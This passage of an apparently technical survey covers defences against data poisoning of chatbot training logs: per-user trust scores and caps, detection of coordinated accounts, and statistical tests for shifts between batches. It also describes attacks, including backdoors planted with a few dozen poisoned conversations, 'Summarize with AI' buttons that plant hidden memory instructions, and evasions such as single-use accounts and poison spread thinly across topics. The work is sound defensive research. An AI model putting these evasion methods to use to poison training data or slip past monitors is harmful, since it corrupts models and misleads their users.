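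The gains may not depend on identifying unreliable people, either. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, had no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues treated all the ratings listed in a given position as coming from one person. The method still improved most results. Some of the benefit may come from discarding near-ties, since the share of pairs treated as ties rose from about 12% to 29% in MultiPref and to 32% in HelpSteer2.

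Filtering by person can also change which opinions the honest data represents. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data and found that the majority judgement about harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Many of those judgements were presumably close, but a provider would still want to check which opinions disappear along with the suspicious users.

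### New accounts and limits on each user

Longer records make hostile users easier to contain, because a hostile user must make all their examples look plausible together. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) quantifies this effect in an idealised case. Each user supplies k examples, a fraction ε of users may supply anything, and each honest user's habits differ from the overall pattern by at most η. The goal is to estimate how often each kind of example occurs. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to η + ε/√k, however many users there are. If 1% of users are hostile, each user supplies 100 examples and honest users are identical, the error can still be about 0.0007. In a log of 100,000 examples, that is several dozen examples, roughly the number Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. If half the users are hostile,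 no method can work without some trusted data. The original algorithms were also very slow, a problem that *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) addresses.

Most users don't have 100 examples. Nearly 95% of WildChat's users had a single conversation, so Ju's score has nothing to average for them. A few ratings are also a poor basis for judging someone. Huang and colleagues found that most of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had labelled very few examples, so their scores were weak evidence of their competence.

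A common statistical remedy is to start everyone at a typical score and let the evidence move it gradually:

user's score = (m × μ + sum of the user's trust scores) / (m + n)

Here n is the number of examples from the user, μ is the typical score and m is the number of examples the starting score counts as. With μ = 0.8 and m = 5, a new user whose only example scores 0.3 gets a score of 0.72. After ten examples at 0.3, the user's score falls to 0.47.

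A high starting score lets an attacker abandon each account before its score falls, but a low one makes the filter discard most honest newcomers. On Copilot, later arrivals used the service differently from earlier ones, so excluding newcomers would also make the training data less representative of current use.

An old account can also be unsafe. Someone could rate 95 answers sincerely, with an average trust score of 0.9, and then submit five poisoned ratings that each score 0.1. With α = 0.5, each poisoned rating would get a final score of about 0.48 and pass any cut-off below that. A provider can reduce this problem by giving recent examples more weight or by scoring each subject separately, but both methods base each score on less evidence.

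Capping how many examples each user can contribute limits poisoning without requiring a judgment about any user. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* calculates, for votes, that an attack needing N actions, with at most m allowed per account, needs N/m accounts, rounded up. An attacker who wants 200 poisoned conversations in the training set needs one account if there is no cap, 20 if the cap is ten, and 200 if the cap is one. Requiring a phone number or another verified credential makes each account more expensive. A cap on a voting site stops enthusiastic users from voting once they reach it, but a chatbot provider can let people chat as much as they like and apply the cap only when choosing training data.

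The cap on each user should be a fixed number of examples, not a share of the data. In a training set of 100,000 examples, a 0.1% limit allows 100 from one person, which is more than Souly's backdoors needed.

The paper on leaderboards suggests setting the cap at a typical user's level of activity, such as the median. In WildChat the cap would be one, which would keep about 55% of the conversations. Most of the discarded conversations would come from heavy users and scripts. On a service with longer records, the same cap would discard much more.

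Caps and trust scores work only if the attacker reuses accounts. If the attacker uses each account only once, a provider would have to find links between the accounts.

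## Finding accounts that submit together

Twenty accounts that each send five poisoned conversations could all have ordinary records. A provider may still find them by looking at what they have in common. For example, the simulated Chatbot Arena attackers who copied the public ranking looked normal individually, but they all voted for the same model whenever it appeared.

Most methods for finding coordinated accounts come from research on social media. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* that a single account changing its username is unremarkable, but several accounts are unlikely to take turns using the same usernames by coincidence.

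### Building a network of accounts

The method starts with a guess about what the attackers' accounts will have in common, called a trace. On Twitter, the traces were usernames, images, retweets, sequences of hashtags and posting times. In a chat log, the trace could be a rare phrase, a company that the responses recommend, or the hour at which conversations arrive. Requiring accounts to match on both topic and hour gives fewer false alarms than using either alone.

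The program lists the traces each account shows and drops accounts with too little activity to compare. It gives rare traces more weight, calculates how similar each pair of accounts is, and links the most similar pairs. Accounts connected by these links, directly or through other accounts, form a group.

Suppose a log has 10,000 accounts, and a provider compares three of them on four phrases. Each phrase gets a TF-IDF weight, here ln(10,000/d), where d is the number of accounts that used the phrase.

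| Phrase | Accounts that used it | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please write in English" | 5,000 | 0.69 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Essay template | 2,000 | 1.61 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Image-prompt template | 1,000 | 2.30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Odd phrase | 20 | 6.21 | Yes | Yes | No |

A common measure of similarity is the cosine. It adds up the squared weights of the phrases two accounts share, then divides by the square root of the product of the two accounts' own totals:

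similarity(A, B) = 38.6 / √(41.7 × 43.9) = 0.90

The similarity is 0.16 for A and C, and 0.28 for B and C. With a cut-off of 0.5, the program links only A and B. If all phrases had the same weight, A and C would be the most similar pair at 0.67, because they share two phrases that thousands of other people also used.

### Overlap that chance can explain

The 0.90 in this example comes from a single shared phrase, so a reviewer would want more evidence. Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of links in three of their five case studies. This rule is easy to apply, but it keeps some links even when the log has no attackers. Pacheco and colleagues suggest randomly shuffling the traces among accounts to see how strong a link can arise by chance, but they left that for future work.

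Suppose 10,000 accounts have each used five phrases, picked at random from 1,000 equally rare ones. The probability that two given accounts share at least two phrases is about 1 in 5,000. But there are 50 million pairs of accounts, so about 10,000 pairs would share at least two phrases by chance, and about 30 would share at least three. The expected number of chance pairs doesn't fall well below one until the threshold is four shared phrases, where it is 0.03. Real users don't pick phrases at random, and students on the same course may share several, so a provider would need a stricter threshold or a better model of ordinary overlap.

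Excluding accounts with little activity causes a different problem. Pacheco and colleagues dropped accounts with fewer than five tweets containing images, eight posts or ten retweets, depending on the study. A minimum of ten conversations would remove almost every WildChat user, along with any attacker who used each account only once. A provider could lower the minimum, but would then have to rely on traces that are suspicious even when they occur only once, such as a long, unusual prompt that two accounts both sent.

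Chains of links can also join accounts that have nothing in common. If A resembles B and B resembles D, all three end up in one group, even if A and D are nothing alike. In the study of shared usernames, the largest group had 722 accounts and 181 names. Pacheco and colleagues used a second algorithm to divide it into 13 smaller groups.

The method found suspicious groups on Twitter. One study linked 315 accounts that posted the same images about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, some for the protesters and some against. Another looked for accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies at the same moment to push up their prices. It found some, along with many groups of spammers and advertisers coordinated for other reasons. Nobody had a full list of the coordinated accounts, so we can't tell from these studies how many the method missed.

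Pacheco and colleagues had bot-detector scores for three of the studies. In two of those, most of the coordinated accounts looked human, so a search for automated accounts would have missed them.

### Accounts that act in lockstep

Facebook had a similar problem with fake likes. Its other defences made it hard for anyone to control many accounts, so attackers used the same few accounts to like many pages. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) designed *CopyCatch* to detect this reuse, which they call lockstep behaviour.

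CopyCatch looks for at least n users who liked the same m pages within a window of length 2Δt for each page. Each page has its own window, so the group can like one page on Monday and another three weeks later. A looser version requires each user to match on only a share ρ of the pages. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.8, a user who liked four of the five pages at the right times would count.

Checking every combination of users and pages would take too long, so the program starts with a set of pages, each with a time window, and finds the users who liked them within those windows. It moves each window to capture more of their likes, then replaces a page if another page covers the same users and more. It repeats these steps until nothing improves. The result may not be the largest group in the data, so Facebook's version ran many searches in parallel. By 2013 the company was using it on a network of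 more than a billion users.

A chatbot provider could treat each claim that users reward with a thumbs up as a "page". CopyCatch could then find an attacker who used the same 20 accounts to promote five false claims, if the accounts promoted each claim within a day. It would not help against an attacker with a single claim, because with m = 1 the definition only requires n people to do the same thing at about the same time, which happens whenever a big news story breaks. An attacker can also avoid detection by using fewer than n accounts at a time.

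### One author's text from many unconnected users

Both methods can flag people who don't know each other. Pacheco and colleagues warn that share buttons on news sites post the same message for everyone who clicks them. In their hashtag study, the largest group on one day consisted of 404 accounts that had all tweeted through Backfire Trump, an app that campaigned for stricter gun laws by posting on its users' behalf.

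Microsoft (2026) found something similar with AI assistants. Some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites, and clicking it sends the assistant a prompt with hidden instructions, such as to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

The companies are trying to influence the memory that the assistant carries between conversations, and Microsoft does not describe this as an attack on training data. But if a provider logs these conversations and later trains on them, the planted text could end up in the training set. In a co-activity network, the users who clicked would look like a tightly connected group because they all sent the same rare text. Their conversations do serve one plan, but it is the company's plan, and the users probably don't know about it.

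Suspending these accounts would punish the people who had been tricked. A cap on each user's contributions would do little, since each person may have clicked only once. The provider would do better to remove the planted text or leave those conversations out of training, and to keep the users' other conversations.

Account histories could help distinguish people who clicked the same button from accounts opened for an attack. The people should have little else in common, while the attack accounts may contain nothing except the attack. This comparison works only for accounts with some history.

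### Campaigns reworded by language models

An attacker can ask a language model to word every message differently. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how much this helps the attacker. They collected messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service, and added invented channels that worked together, usually ten at a time. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, and either one or four posts that promoted a made-up story. A language model wrote all of these posts.

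Five detectors then scored every channel by how closely it matched others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis evaluated the detectors with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign channel scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. ROC-AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | ROC-AUC | Harder campaign | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
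| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | Posts with a link | 1.00 | Posts without a link | No better than chance |
| Similar wording | Stories with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague stories without names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four story posts a day | 1.00 | One vague story post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

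The detector for similar meaning compared embeddings to find close matches within six hours. It did well even when half the campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Near-duplicate matching would miss such translations.

The scores of 0.87 and 0.94 for quiet campaigns are less useful than they look, because real channels far outnumbered campaign channels. On average, at most one of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, catching eight of the ten campaign channels meant also flagging about 17% of the real ones, or roughly 30, so only about one in five flagged channels belonged to the campaign.

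These false alarms were unevenly distributed. The detector flagged 30% of the channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis classed as alternative geopolitics and none of the Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies resemble each other even without coordinating. Some of the false alarms may also have been real coordination, since nobody knows for certain which Telegram channels work together. Chatbot users who share templates or come from the same online community could be flagged in the same way.

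A chat provider would also have much less text from each account. Each invented channel published more than 150 posts in two weeks, while most WildChat users had one conversation.

In another test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced most of the real channels with simulated ones run by a language model. The detector that looks for similar meaning then did little better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, mainly because the ordinary channels now resembled each other. Their median similarity score was about 40 times that of real channels. The campaign channels also published more cover posts in this test, which made them harder to find.

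In hosted interaction, the provider's model writes every response, so even unrelated users may get similar responses. This suggests that a provider should give more weight to similar prompts than to similar responses when linking accounts, although the Telegram experiment didn't test this.

Some features of a message can survive rewording. In *Large Language Models Reveal Information Operation Goals, Tactics, and Narrative Frames*, Burghardt, Chen and Lerman (2024) linked Twitter accounts that used the same three or more hashtags in the same order. They reasoned that people who reword a message usually leave its hashtags unchanged. Chat prompts rarely contain hashtags, but a provider could try comparing prompts by the order of their instructions or by their overall design. For instance, all of Hillel's poisoned prompts, however worded, are requests for the model to choose at random between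 two statements.

Burghardt and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 describe the apparent goal of each group of accounts, which could save a reviewer time. Its descriptions of 126 known influence campaigns were close to those written by experts. But this was an easy test, because GPT-3.5 had written the posts itself from the experts' descriptions.

### How Anthropic found networks of accounts

Anthropic has grouped conversations by meaning to find networks of accounts on its own chatbot. Its system, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), first uses a language model to summarise some aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. It then converts the summaries into embeddings and groups them with k-means. A model reads examples from each group, titles and describes the group, and arranges the groups into broader categories for an analyst to browse.

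Anthropic normally hides groups that contain only a few accounts or conversations, to protect privacy. It turns this rule off for safety investigations and lets a few staff trace the results back to individual accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues report three cases:

- Many accounts asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules.
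- Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to get Claude to take part in sexually explicit role-play.
- Several accounts with heavy traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission.

In each case, staff examined the suspicious group and investigated the accounts before Anthropic removed them. The company does not act on Clio's groups alone. It doesn't usually ban people for a single violation of its content rules, but it removed the role-play accounts because they were coordinated.

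These cases show that a provider can find coordinated accounts in a real chat log even when no single message reveals them. Several of the networks used prompts in formats that simple string matching would have missed. None of the cases was a poisoning attack, however. The people involved wanted Claude's output or money, and there is no sign they wanted to change a later model.

It is harder to say how well Clio would find poisoning, because Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent or how many networks Clio missed. In their best-known test, Clio sorted 19,476 synthetic conversations into broad topics with 94% accuracy, but the conversations included no hidden attackers.

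A small attack could go unnoticed inside a larger group. Clio found thousands of groups in a million conversations, or hundreds of conversations per group on average. Fifty to ninety poisoned conversations about a bank might end up in a group about personal finance. The summaries could also leave out an odd trigger phrase. An analyst could reduce this risk by asking the model a more specific question about each conversation, such as whether the answer recommends a company, but would have to suspect that kind of attack first.

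Clio is cheap enough to run often. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so a million would cost about $490 at the same rate.

### Starting from distorted ratings

All these methods look for similar accounts first and check later whether those accounts did any harm. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) reverse the order in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*. Their program first looks for unusual ratings without using information about who gave them, then checks which accounts keep appearing where the ratings are unusual.

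For each product and period, the program compares the distribution of ratings, H, with the usual distribution for that product, R:

d = W₁(H, R) − b

W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Small samples always differ a little from the usual distribution, so b subtracts the distance that chance alone would produce on average. An account's score is then:

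S = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₜdₜ

Here aₜ is the number of ratings the account gave in period t.

When ratings are thumbs up or thumbs down, W₁ is the difference between two percentages. Suppose people usually like 70% of a chatbot's answers about savings accounts. One week they like 40 of 50, or 80%, so W₁ is 0.10. Random variation in 50 ratings would produce an average distance of about 0.05, so subtracting that from W₁ gives a d of 0.05. The next week they like 36 of 50, or 72%, so W₁ is 0.02 and d is about −0.03. An account that gave two ratings in the first week and one in the second scores 2 × 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.07.

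The subtraction keeps active honest users from building up high scores. In simulated data with no attack, the uncorrected distance averaged 0.045 per period, but the corrected value averaged almost exactly zero.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, with synthetic attackers added. In selected blocks of 30 reviews, they changed six ratings to five stars and assigned the changed reviews to invented accounts. They kept the changed ratings the same throughout and varied only how many products each invented account reviewed. The table compares the ROC-AUC of their score with that of counting each account's reviews.

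| Products per invented account | Guo's score | Counting reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 0.797 | 1.000 |

The new score got better at finding invented accounts as the attacker reused them, but counting reviews worked far better as soon as an account reviewed two products. Few real reviewers had rated several of the selected products, so the invented accounts stood out by their number of reviews alone. Guo and colleagues ranked the invented accounts among about 1.68 million real ones. To find half of the invented accounts, someone would have to inspect 907 accounts if they were ranked by review count and 5,144 if they were ranked by the new score.

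An attacker might avoid standing out by being no more active than other users. To test this, Guo and colleagues gave each attacking account a twin that appeared in the same places at the same times, but with the original ratings. Counting could not distinguish the attacking accounts from their twins, while the new method reached 0.744.

Guo and colleagues' method also improved detection when combined with a co-activity score. They tested a mixture of accounts that distorted ratings without working in fixed teams and accounts that worked in fixed teams without distorting ratings. Their score reached 0.624 on this mixture. A simple co-activity score, which counted how often an account reviewed the same products as another account beyond the first time, reached 0.750. Putting the two scores on the same scale and adding them raised the result to 0.874. Some improvement was to be expected, because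 they built the mixture so that each score could detect only one kind of account.

Ordinary change is a serious problem for this method. In later, unaltered Amazon reviews, d averaged 0.104, more than the 0.076 that the attack added on average. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each attacked block with its original version, which a provider watching a live log can't do.

A small attack can make the attackers look more honest than other accounts. When only three of the 30 ratings changed, the new ratings tended to move the block closer to its historical pattern, and ROC-AUC fell to 0.182. When nine changed, it rose to 0.838.

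Guo and colleagues did not test the method on chat logs, where many topics would have too few ratings to establish a usual pattern. They also exclude attackers who can discard accounts after one use, because the score did no better than guessing when each account appeared only once (first row of the table).

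## Measuring change in topic and style between batches

An attacker who uses each account only once leaves no accounts to link, but the poisoned conversations still change the log as a whole. A provider can look for that change by comparing the new batch with the reference window, without knowing who sent each conversation.

### What a monitor can compare

The simplest measurements are shares and averages, such as the share of conversations on each topic or in each language, the average prompt length, and the share of responses that people liked. Prompts and responses are best measured separately, because a new version of the provider's model can change every response overnight.

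*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes virtual drift, in which only the inputs change, from real drift, in which the same inputs start to receive different labels. In a chat log, the inputs are prompts and the labels can be ratings. Exam season changes the prompts, while an attack like Hillel's also changes which answers get a thumbs up. A provider should therefore compare the share of thumbs-up ratings within each topic as well as across the whole log.

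Style features describe how people write, whatever the subject. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" are useful because they appear in writing on every topic and writers rarely choose them deliberately. Punctuation, capital letters and sentence length can also help. Instead of this list of features, an authorship embedding uses a model trained to place texts by the same person close together, even when their topics differ. It might show that one person wrote the prompts of twenty accounts. But a short prompt contains little evidence of style, and an attacker who had a language model reword the prompts would probably hide most of that evidence.

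Some measurements change just because the amount of text changes. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) initially compared samples by the entropy of their vocabulary, which is higher when the words are more varied. The entropy depended strongly on the number of words in a sample, so the study recalculated it for samples of equal size. A provider whose log has doubled since last month also needs to compare samples of equal size.

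### How language models change people's style

People increasingly write with the help of language models, so the style of a log can change without any attack. The best measurements come from scientific papers. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) studied more than 15 million abstracts and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024.

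An earlier version of the paper, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), gives figures for individual words. It extends each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024. It then uses the ratio of real to predicted frequency to pick out rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as predicted, and the difference to pick out common words such as "potential", whose share of abstracts was 4.5 percentage points higher than predicted.

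The pandemic also changed the vocabulary of these abstracts, but almost all the new words were content words such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, nearly all the words whose use rose unexpectedly were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A monitor could sort its own list of rising words into content and style words. New content words often reflect the news. A rise in style words across unrelated topics suggests that people have changed their writing tools.

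A word's increase understates the use of language models, because they don't put the word in every text. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for this with a mixture formula:

f = (1 − β) × h + β × m

Here f is the share of all texts that contain the word, h and m are the shares among texts written without and with a language model, and β is the share of texts written with one. Rearranging gives β = (f − h)/(m − h). Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't exceed 1, so setting it to 1 gives a minimum for β. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with a predicted 33% without language models, so β was at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%. By analyzing many words together, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of full papers showed signs of language model use by then.

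If a provider knew which word to count, it could use the same formula to estimate a poisoned share, with h as the word's frequency in clean conversations and m as its frequency in poisoned ones.

Another approach estimates m by generating the machine-written text. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) applies it to peer reviews for AI conferences. The researchers gave a language model the instructions that human reviewers receive, had it write reviews, and measured how often each word appeared in those reviews and in human ones. They checked the method on mixtures with a known share of machine text, then applied it to the real reviews. As *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) writes the formula, the likelihood of a sentence is:

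L(α) = (1 − α) × L_H + α × L_A

L_H and L_A are the probabilities of the sentence's words in human and machine text, and the program chooses the α that makes all the sentences together most likely. The thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that, by this estimate, language models had substantially changed or written between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences.

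Such estimates depend on the prompts and models used to generate the comparison text. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies that applied this approach to the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and produced estimates of 18% and 35%.

Removing machine-written prompts one at a time doesn't reliably avoid the problem. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that a detector which did well on its own benchmark did much worse on others, and that training it on several benchmarks didn't fully solve this. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found that people are also picking up words that GPT models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", in their spontaneous speech. Attackers and honest users can both write with language models, so a rise in these words is weak evidence of malicious intent.

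### Measures of difference

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two sets of shares, such as the topic mixes of two months:

JSD = ½ × Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ × Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Topic i has share pᵢ in the old batch and qᵢ in the new one, and mᵢ is their average. JSD measures how much information the topic of a conversation gives about which batch it came from, when the batch is chosen at random. It is 0 when the topic mixes are identical and 1 when the batches have no topics in common.

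If essays rise from 10% to 20% of a log during exam season, while code falls from 30% to 27% and everything else from 60% to 53%, JSD is about 0.014. If 5% of ordinary conversations are about finance, and an attacker's 100 bank conversations make up 1% of a 10,000-conversation batch, finance rises to 5.95% and JSD is only about 0.0003. That is less than the roughly 0.001 that random variation alone would produce with 30 topics and 10,000 conversations in each batch. Comparing only the share of finance conversations detects the change better, with a z-score of about 3.

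Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues set out in 2012, works on embeddings, so it doesn't need a list of topics. It gives each pair of conversations a similarity between 0 and 1, κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between their embeddings and σ is often the median distance in the data. Then:

MMD² = average κ within the old batch + average κ within the new batch − 2 × average κ between the batches

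If the batches come from the same distribution, conversations are about as similar across batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the program shuffles the conversations between the batches many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as it was for the original batches. It should move each user's conversations together, since conversations from the same user aren't independent.

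MMD is poor at detecting rare poison. If a share e of the new batch is poisoned and nothing else has changed, the true MMD² is e² times what it would be if the whole batch were poisoned, so with 1% poison it is one ten-thousandth as large. MMD is also slow on large batches, because two batches of a million conversations require about two trillion comparisons. Sampling 1,000 conversations makes it fast, but if 0.025% of the log is poisoned, the sample has a 78% chance of containing no poison.

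The classifier two-sample test, described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), measures how well a classifier can tell old examples from new ones. A program labels every old example 0 and every new one 1, shuffles them, and sets some aside for testing. It trains a classifier on the rest to predict the label, then measures its accuracy on the test examples. If nothing has changed, accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard error of 1/(2√n) for n test examples. With 10,000 test conversations, an accuracy of 52% is four standard errors above chance.

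Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on papers from a machine-learning conference. It distinguished all five pairs of topics in every trial, with test sets of 138 to 394 papers. But these were complete changes of topic. When only a share e of the new batch is unusual, even a perfect classifier can reach an accuracy of only 50% plus half of e, because it can do no better than chance on the rest. Their formula for the test's power implies that detecting 1% poison four times out of five at the 5% level would take about 62,000 test conversations, and detecting 0.025% poison would take about 99 million.

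*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its accuracy. This should detect rare poison better, because a few conversations with a very high probability of belonging to the new batch can outweigh thousands with probabilities near chance. The classifier would still have to learn to recognize the poison from the few poisoned conversations in its training portion. Reviewers can also rank conversations by these probabilities to decide which to read first, which they can't do with a single MMD figure.

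### How the tests perform

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared shift detectors on photographs and handwritten digits. They altered the image sets, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing some of one class, and recorded how often each method detected the change.

The best method ran the images through an existing classifier and compared the classifier's output for each label separately. The comparisons used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, with a Bonferroni correction. This method detected 47% of shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000, while the classifier two-sample test detected 21% and 67%. From 1,000 images, the best version of MMD detected 61% of shifts, compared with 70% for the separate tests. Rabanser and colleagues did not run MMD on larger samples because it required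 too much computation.

The share of altered images made a large difference. For the best method, the detection rates were:

| Share of images altered | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may be better when only 10% of the data is unusual, and Souly's attack on GPT-3.5-turbo worked with less than 0.1%. Rabanser and colleagues also don't offer their approach as a defence against attackers, because the summaries it compares can stay the same while the underlying data changes.

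Their tests also flagged a shift that nobody had introduced. The standard training and test sets of handwritten digits should be random samples from the same collection, differing only in size, yet the sixes in one set lean slightly to the right. The difference was very highly statistically significant but had no practical effect on the classifier.

*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) applies this kind of test to text. It pools the two batches and counts how many old examples have another old example as their nearest neighbour. With 1,000 examples in each batch and no change, the count should be about 500. On embeddings of scientific abstracts, the test reliably separated human-written text from GPT-4's once the samples were large enough. Its theoretical threshold gave the wrong false alarm rate on real embeddings, but setting the threshold by shuffling the batch labels, as with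 MMD, corrected this.

In that experiment, GPT-4 wrote every abstract in one of the two samples. A small group of poisoned conversations in an otherwise ordinary batch would barely affect the count, because their nearest neighbours would mostly be each other and the test counts only old examples. A provider looking for poison could count new examples instead.

A test on text also needs a realistic baseline for ordinary change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared samples of 1,000 English prompts from WildChat using MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is near 1 for similar batches and near 0 for very different ones. Random samples from the whole log scored 0.96 on average. Samples from different periods scored 0.54, samples from different groups of users 0.61, and samples from different places only 0.05.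 The last score may be low partly because a few busy users dominate a city's prompts.

A monitor that used random samples as the standard for "no change" would therefore raise an alarm almost every month. As with phrase counts, the differences between earlier months are a better standard. Leaving out everything new can also make the model worse. In Seegmiller and Preum's tests, models fine-tuned only on older prompts won 37% of comparisons and lost 44% against models that were also fine-tuned on newer prompts.

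### Why rare poison disappears in a large log

Suppose a share e of the new batch is poisoned, and the poisoned conversations differ from clean ones by d standard deviations on some feature. The poison moves the batch's average by e × d standard deviations. With n conversations in each batch, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. The z-score is therefore about:

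z = e × d × √(n/2)

Suppose each batch contains a million conversations and d = 5. For a yes-or-no feature, d = 5 describes quite distinctive poison: every poisoned conversation has the feature, but only about 4% of clean ones do. If 1% of the batch is poisoned, the z-score is about 35. If only 0.025% is poisoned, or 250 conversations, the z-score is about 0.9, which could easily arise by chance. A harmless drift of 0.02 standard deviations across all users gives a z-score of about 14.

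A drift of that size is plausible. The use of "these" in biomedical abstracts rose by about 0.36 standard deviations over three years, or 0.01 a month. Between two monthly batches of a million texts each, that monthly rise would give a z-score of about 7.

Collecting more data makes the problem worse if the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, as Souly's results suggest. With b poisoned conversations, e is b/n and the formula becomes z = b × d/√(2n), so z falls as the log grows. The table uses 250 poisoned conversations, d = 5 and a harmless drift of 0.02.

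| Conversations in each batch | Share poisoned | z for the poison | z for the harmless drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.9 | 14.1 |

A large z-score shows that a change is probably real, but not that it is large. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) addresses this by reporting an effect size separately from the p-value when it compares a model's outputs. A provider can also build ordinary variation into the test. If a feature's monthly average normally varies by τ standard deviations, the formula becomes:

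z = e × d/√(2/n + 2τ²)

With τ = 0.02, the harmless drift scores about 0.7 and no longer stands out. But the score for 1% poison also falls, from 35 to 1.8, and no amount of extra data would raise it much.

### Testing within topics, languages and user groups

A provider can undo some of the dilution by splitting the log into slices and testing each one. If all 250 poisoned conversations are about finance, and finance makes up 1% of a million conversations, then 2.5% of the finance slice is poisoned. Testing that slice alone raises the z-score from 0.9 to 8.8 (first row of the table). If a slice contains all of the poison and a share s of the log, testing it alone multiplies the original z-score by 1/√s.

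Each slice adds tests, but the Bonferroni threshold rises slowly. Testing 50 features in each of 100 topics requires 5,000 tests, with a threshold of about 4.3. Splitting each topic further by 20 languages and three groups of users requires 300,000 tests, but raises the threshold only to 5.1. However, the slices would then have a mean of 167 conversations, and many would be too small for reliable averages.

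Real changes within slices are a bigger problem than chance. A new tax law can greatly change the finance questions in a month when the rest of the log stays the same. Allowing for ordinary variation of 0.02 standard deviations lowers the finance slice's score from 8.8 to about 4.0, just below the threshold for 5,000 tests. The slice would still be near the top of a reviewer's list, unless many other topics had changed more. Smaller topics probably also vary more from month to month than the log as a whole.

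Small attacks are easier to detect in smaller slices. Fifty poisoned conversations in a slice of 10,000 have a z-score of 1.8 before allowing for ordinary variation, while fifty in a slice of 1,000 have a z-score of 5.6. Slicing by topic doesn't help if the attacker spreads the poison evenly over every topic, because each slice then has the same poisoned share as the whole log but fewer conversations. A backdoor meant to work on any question could be spread this way. An attack meant to teach the model one false claim is harder to spread, because the poisoned conversations have to mention the claim.

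Analysts can also group the log by user. Seegmiller and Preum grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent each day. An attack from new accounts would appear mostly among the newest users, but on Copilot, ordinary newcomers also behaved differently from users who joined earlier. The most useful comparison is therefore of this month's newcomers with last month's, rather than with everyone else.

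Languages need their own references too. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* compares each country and field with both a pooled reference and one built from its own texts. The choice could matter a great deal, because Holzwarth and colleagues found that papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers had used the marker words much less often before 2023. A pooled reference could therefore make a group look unusual even if its writing hasn't changed.

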